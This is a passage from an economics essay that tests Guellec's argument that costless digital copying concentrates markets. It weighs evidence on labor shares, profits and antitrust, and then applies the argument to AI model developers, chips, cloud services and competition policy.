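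Guellec's other source, Barkai's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (2020), measures profits directly. It calculates the cost of capital as the value of the capital stock times the return that investors require. Pure profit is the value added that remains after wages, taxes and this cost. AcaWiki's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* gives the figures from the 2016 version that Guellec cites. Between 1984 and 2014, labor's share fell from 65.3 to 58.6 percent and capital's from 24.2 to 16.9 percent, while pure profit rose from 2.2 to 15.7 percent. On these figures, payments for machines and other capital do not explain the fall in labor's share, because capital's share fell too.

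The main objection concerns the required return. Karabarbounis and Neiman, in *Accounting for Factorless Income*, point out that profits calculated this way rise whenever interest rates fall. Software also cannot explain the higher profits of earlier decades. Karabarbounis and Neiman note that profits by this measure were higher in the 1960s and 1970s than in recent years, and Barkai and Benzell (2018), in *70 Years of US Corporate Profits*, found a higher profit share just after the Second World War than in 2015.

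Karabarbounis and Neiman think the most promising explanation is that the true cost of capital differs from what bond returns suggest. A growing risk premium would create such a gap, so some of what Guellec cites as evidence of rents may belong to his risk channel. If capital is worth twice a year's value added, each extra percentage point of required return turns 2 points of "profit" into a cost of capital. The required return would then have to rise by almost 7 points to account for the whole increase in profit since 1984, so a risk premium is more likely to explain part of the increase than all of it.

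Another complication is that most of the growth in US companies' profits relative to GDP has come from abroad. *Evidence does not suggest competition has declined and antitrust policies need overhaul*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that domestic profits were about 10 percent of GDP in 1960 and 10.8 percent in 2020, while foreign profits rose from under 1 percent to almost 4 percent. ITIF takes this as evidence that competition in the United States has not weakened. The rise in foreign profits would also fit Guellec's argument that American firms are winning world markets, though companies can also book profits abroad for tax reasons.

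### Weaker antitrust as a rival explanation

Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon attribute US concentration to policy, arguing that weaker antitrust enforcement and higher barriers to entry have protected large American firms from competition. The table compares the evidence one would expect under each explanation.

| Observation | Tougher competition (Autor) | Digital scale (Guellec) | Weaker antitrust | Evidence |
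|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of sales | Rises | Rises | Rises | Rose in all six US sectors |
| Productivity in concentrating industries | Grows faster | Grows faster | Does not grow faster | Grew somewhat faster |
| Typical firm's markup | Falls | No clear prediction | Rises | Flat or falling |
| Turnover among leading firms | No clear prediction | Rises | Falls | Fell after 2000 |
| Trends where enforcement is stricter | Similar | Similar | Weaker | Disputed |

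Autor and colleagues rely heavily on the last row. They find rising concentration and falling labor shares in Europe too, even though European authorities have acted more aggressively against large firms. Gutiérrez and Philippon, with Robin Döttling, had reported falling concentration in Europe. OECD researchers traced the difference to the commercial database the three had used. In nearly complete company records, the top tenth of European firms increased their share of sales by 2 percentage points in manufacturing and 3 in services between 2001 and 2012.

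Studies of single industries also favor technology as the explanation. In Network Law Review's *Rising Market Power*, Miller reviews industries with decades of detailed data and concludes that technology caused most of the change. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, go further and argue that the evidence shows no widespread decline in competition. A reply in The Sling objects that their method of assessing evidence could never find rising concentration. Miller and Yurukoglu also wrote the comment on markups with Benkard, so the three papers are not independent assessments.

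The explanations are also compatible. In *Technology, growth, and inequality*, Qureshi (2021) argues that digital technology pushes markets toward a few winners and that weak enforcement lets those winners buy their challengers. Guellec's examples of Instagram and WhatsApp fit this combined account, which would also explain why turnover fell rather than rising as he expected.

### How far the underlying trends hold up

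Guellec cites official figures in which the US labor share fell from 64 percent in the postwar decades to 58 percent. Axios's more recent figure of 51.4 percent uses a different measure, so it does not show a further drop. Guellec also notes that the official series depends on how statisticians divide the income of the self-employed between labor and capital, though the decline remains when the self-employed are excluded.

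A more basic problem is how to count software and research. Suppose a firm has value added of 100 and pays 65 in wages, including 10 to programmers who write software for its own use. If statisticians start counting that software as investment, value added rises to 110 and the labor share drops from 65 to 59 percent, although nobody's pay has changed. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argue that the US labor share would have fallen little without this kind of change. Guellec cites them as evidence that digital innovation matters, but their result weakens his case, because the extra capital income is not a rent if it only repays the cost of writing software.

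Autor and colleagues answer that accounting rules cannot explain why payroll fell relative to sales, or why sales became more concentrated. This is a good answer for manufacturing, where payroll fell by 6.7 points relative to sales, but a weak one for wholesale and services, where the ratio hardly moved.

The fall in the labor share is less certain outside the United States. Autor and colleagues show that it fell in ten of twelve rich countries, all but Sweden and the United Kingdom. But national accounts count the rental value of homes as capital income, so more expensive housing lowers the labor share even if no employer pays less. Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton removed housing and treated self-employment consistently, and found that the labor share had been roughly stable in most advanced economies other than the United States. This is a problem for Guellec's argument, because software costs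 no more to copy in France than in the United States. It also makes the antitrust explanation more plausible, since that explanation predicts a difference between the two countries. However, company accounts show falling labor shares in manufacturing in all six European countries that Autor's team examined, though only over five years in each.

National concentration figures can also mislead because concentration can rise nationally without rising locally. Conversable Economist's *The skeptical view in favor of an antitrust push* (2018) gives the economist Carl Shapiro's example of restaurant chains replacing local restaurants. National concentration rises, but a town may have as many places to eat as before. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and co-authors found that local concentration fell in many industries while national concentration rose. A study by Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang, quoted in Marginal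 Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021), found that concentration in markets for specific products had fallen since 1994 both nationally and locally. It rose only in broader sectors, which the researchers explain by efficient firms entering one another's markets. These findings matter more for Guellec's claim that digitalization concentrates the whole economy than for search engines and software, where customers everywhere choose among the same few suppliers.

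Concentration also began to rise long before software. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann found that the largest US companies' share of business assets had grown for about a century. It grew mainly in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and mainly in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. The increases were larger in industries that invested more in research and information technology. These findings support Guellec's emphasis on scale, and he describes mass production as an earlier and weaker form of the same process. But digital copying can explain at most the later phase, and mainly in the service industries where software spread.

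## Whether AI markets fit the argument, and what competition policy follows

Guellec says little about AI, but his claims are specific enough to test. In a footnote to the chapter, he treats AI as an exception to his rule that a radical change of technology normally helps newcomers, as when the personal computer replaced the mainframe. He wrote that the main players in AI were the same as on the internet, because access to large amounts of data mattered in both. He added that machine learning strengthens firms that already hold data, since algorithms improve as they process more of it.

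In the Paris talk, Guellec said that private companies determine how AI develops because governments cannot pay experts as much as the companies do. He compared governments with the regulators of 2000, who saw the market for financial derivatives grow rapidly but could not afford the specialists who might have explained it.

He made all these remarks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and he does not appear to have written about generative AI since. Applying his argument to today's language models therefore goes beyond what he has argued himself.

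### What it costs to train a model and to run one

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, separate the large fixed cost of training a general model from the smaller cost of adapting it to a task and the cost of answering each query. The computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated 130 million dollars, and spending on computing power for leading models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights, which costs almost nothing to copy, so the weights are a pure case of digital non-rivalry.

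Each answer from an AI model costs money to produce, because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and each token requires a new calculation on expensive chips. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens from its GPT-4o model, which was probably close to what they cost to produce. At that rate, a 500-token answer cost half a cent, and a company giving away a billion such answers a day would have spent $5 million a day. In 2018 Guellec had treated the energy cost of data centers as practically zero.

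AI labs spend a significant amount on each answer, which weakens the advantage of size. Suppose training costs 1 billion dollars a year and serving each user costs 60 dollars a year. A lab with 50 million users spends 80 dollars per user, and a lab with 100 million users spends 70 dollars, an eighth less. If serving users cost nothing, the labs would spend 20 and 10 dollars per user, and the larger lab could charge half the smaller one's price.

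Cheaper computing may not bring marginal cost back toward zero, because customers use more of it. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than chatbots do. If the price of a token falls by 80 percent and a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* gives this as a reason why AI could become more expensive to use even as token prices fall.

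Rising training costs tend to reduce the number of labs the market can support. Suppose customers pay labs 10 billion dollars a year more than it costs to run the models, and each lab has to spend 1 billion a year on training. The market can support ten labs. If training costs then triple while the market doubles, it can support six. Korinek and Vipra think this strengthens the tendency toward natural monopoly, but they leave open whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

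### Competition among model developers

So far the number of competitors has grown. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had models that surpassed the original GPT-4. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. It also tracks which models offer the best performance at each price. The number of developers with a model in that group rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and models usually stay in it for only a few months. Guellec expected cheap entry to produce this kind of rapid turnover, but entry at the frontier is expensive.

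The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Even a monopolist usually lowers its price when its costs fall, so profit margins are better evidence of competition than falling prices. In 2024, according to observers whom Korinek and Vipra cite, the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models and left little to pay for training. AI labs therefore compete on price as well as on new products, which Guellec did not expect.

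Newcomers have also done better than Guellec expected. OpenAI and Anthropic lead the market, and neither was an internet incumbent. OpenAI got ahead of Google even though Google had the search data and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its model ranked among the top three. AI has followed Guellec's general rule about radical technologies more closely than the exception he made for AI.

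Data seems to matter less than Guellec thought. User data is not the main source of better models, and labs can produce training data with their own models, which in effect replaces data with computing power. Paunov and Guellec noted in 2018 that researchers were trying to reduce the amount of data that machine learning needs. But data still matters. By one count, 79 percent of US news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, while Google and Meta can train on what people post on their own platforms.

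Small differences in quality have not produced a single winner either. On a public ranking from November 2024, users comparing two answers would have preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's about 55 percent of the time. Buyers this evenly split lack the agreement that opera lovers had about Pavarotti, and they have little reason to settle on one supplier. In 2026 the OECD still described leadership at the frontier as highly contested, with large technology companies and specialized labs both gaining and losing places.

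Sales were concentrated in fewer firms than technical ability was. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, received 69 percent of spending on generative AI. GPT-4 still had a clear lead then, so the figure fits Guellec's argument. But OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue after other labs caught up in quality, which suggests that habit and reputation also protect it.

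Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for others to download and run, limit what any leader can charge. Meta adopted this strategy in 2023, when its models were behind the leaders' and it earned its money from advertising. The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the best closed ones. A lab can therefore charge a premium only for what its model does better than a free one, and only until the free ones catch up. Open weights are the purest case of digital non-rivalry in AI, and they reduce market power because their owners choose not to exclude others. But Meta's license still excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and a developer can keep its next model closed.

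Korinek and Vipra warn that the present competition may not last. Many digital platforms faced years of rapid entry and heavy losses before a few survivors earned monopoly rents. Language models have weaker network effects than platforms, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. But a lab with a better model can use it to develop the next one faster, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. If this advantage grows with each generation, a lead of a few months could become permanent. Guellec's argument does not include this mechanism, in which one product helps to develop the next.

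### Chips, cloud services and applications

AI markets are most concentrated where an extra unit is expensive to supply. In 2023 Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most models, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. Costless copying cannot be the main reason for this concentration, because each additional chip or data center takes materials, energy and labor. High fixed costs, long development times and the cost of switching suppliers explain more of it. Guellec's argument does apply to CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips, because it costs almost nothing to copy. Nvidia's chip designs are ideas too, but they must be built into physical chips.

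In cloud services, the internet's incumbents are as central to AI as Guellec expected, but more because of their computing power and money than their data. By late 2024 Microsoft had put close to 14 billion dollars into OpenAI, and for a time it was OpenAI's only cloud provider. Alphabet and Amazon invested in Anthropic. A company that both invests in a lab and supplies its computing power can collect part of the lab's rent in each role, even if its own models never lead. Guellec was also right that private companies would steer the technology. The five largest US technology firms spent 400 billion dollars on capital investment in 2025, which few governments could match, and the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022.

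Large companies have also hired start-ups' staff and licensed their technology instead of buying them. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company 650 million dollars for a license. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra call these deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" and link them to training costs that small labs could no longer afford. The deals fit Guellec's claim that incumbents absorb successful challengers, but the most successful ones, OpenAI and Anthropic, have so far stayed independent.

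AI applications are closest to the digital markets Guellec studied. Google and Microsoft have added AI to office software that their customers already use. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, notes that established firms combine this kind of distribution with privileged access to computing power and other inputs. Such a company does not need the best model, because many customers will accept a slightly worse one that comes with software they already have. This fits Guellec's list of barriers that protect incumbents much better than it fits his tournament, in which the best offer wins.

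### Guellec's policy proposals

Guellec and Paunov accept that innovators need some market rent to recover their costs, but argue that too much rent is harmful. They want governments to act in advance to change the market conditions that let firms extract rents through anticompetitive practices, without restraining innovation. They do not say at what level rents become harmful, and in the Paris talk Guellec said that nobody really knew where competition authorities should set the bar. AI makes that level harder to judge, because a lab that charges far more than its running costs may only be recovering what it spent on training.

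Most of the detailed proposals concern data. In the 2018 OECD paper, Guellec and Paunov recommend opening data from public services and publicly funded research. Their example is TransportAPI, a British company that uses government data to supply timetables and live departures. They are more cautious about business data. If a manufacturer had to publish data on how customers use its products, a platform with better analysts could place itself between the manufacturer and those customers. Newspapers lost much of their advertising income to internet platforms in this way. In the EPFL interview, Guellec suggested a temporary exclusive right for scientific data, under which researchers would share their data within six months of using it in a publication.

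Guellec and Paunov also want governments to help create markets for data. Firms would be paid for the data they collect, and start-ups could buy data they cannot collect themselves. But much data is worth little outside its original setting, and buyers cannot easily judge its quality. Guellec remarked in Paris that companies do not trade data like apples or carrots, and admitted that these markets were hardly growing.

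He had two doubts about forcing companies to share data. A company that must give its data to competitors will hesitate to collect it, and the competitors may not be able to use it as well. The second doubt partly offsets the first. If Walmart could do little with Amazon's data, sharing it would do Amazon little harm and barely reduce its incentive to collect more. Sharing reduces that incentive most when rivals can use the data well, which is also when it helps competition most.

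He was equally skeptical of radical plans for Google. Nationalizing it might make the US federal government its owner, which he doubted his audience would want. Splitting it up would also require some state to act, and would destroy useful links between the search engine and Google's other services. He thought it was probably too late to build a European Google.

Guellec and Paunov's remaining proposals are less developed. They ask competition authorities to review their rules on takeovers and technical standards, and to cooperate across borders because digital markets are global. They also want to adapt intellectual property law to AI. Patent offices refuse inventions that would be obvious to "a person skilled in the art". If the law counted an AI system as such a person, fewer inventions would qualify for patents in fields such as combinatorial chemistry, and fewer firms would earn patent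 rents there.

Small firms would get easier credit and technical advice, as in Germany and the Netherlands. A large company can digitalize one department at a time, while a small one may not survive a failed attempt. This support would help small firms use AI but would not reduce the market power of the companies that sell it.

### What authorities have done

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, in force since November 2022, is close to what Guellec recommended, because it sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. These "gatekeepers" must tell the European Commission about planned takeovers of digital companies. Google must also give rival search engines access to anonymized data on queries and clicks, on fair terms.

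Another rule stops gatekeepers from combining personal data from different services without the user's consent. Korinek and Vipra suggest similar barriers for AI, so that cloud and model companies could not freely use data from one service to train models for another. Since no other firm would receive the data, this would avoid the problem Guellec sees with data sharing, which is that the strongest firms make the best use of shared data. But it would also remove some of the links between services that he wanted to keep.

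The act predates ChatGPT, and its list of covered services includes search engines and virtual assistants but not AI models. The Commission had to review the act by May 2026, and in its consultation it asked how the rules should apply to AI. In January 2026 it also opened proceedings to specify how Google must share search data, including whether AI chatbot providers are eligible to receive it.

In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 he refused, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. He instead ordered Google to share parts of its search index and user data with qualified competitors, and banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for its Gemini chatbot. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked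 the court to suspend the data sharing during the appeal.

Guellec had asked which state would split up Google. The United States had the power to do so, but its court chose a remedy closer to his preferences. If the data sharing goes ahead, it will also test his view that the most capable firms gain most from open data. OpenAI told the court that access to Google's search technology would improve ChatGPT. If companies like OpenAI benefit and small search engines do not, Google will have less market power, but the market may still have only a few large sellers.

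Competition authorities have investigated AI more than they have regulated it. In July 2024 the two US antitrust agencies, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and the EU's competition commissioner issued a joint statement raising concerns about control of key inputs, the extension of existing market power into AI, and partnerships between large companies and AI labs. These concerns support Guellec's view of the role of incumbents, though they extend well beyond data. The statement is also a modest example of the cross-border cooperation he wanted, but enforcement is still mostly territorial. He noted in 2018 that Facebook would not apply the EU's data protection rules in the rest of the world, and the Digital Markets Act likewise covers only services offered in the EU.

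The OECD warns that regulators may hamper innovation if they act early, but that a few firms may become too entrenched to challenge if they wait. Guellec described much the same trade-off in 2018. The case for acting early is stronger for takeovers, because the buyer would keep the business secrets it had learned even if the companies were later separated. Price controls on AI models would be harder to justify while eight developers compete at the frontier and prices are falling.
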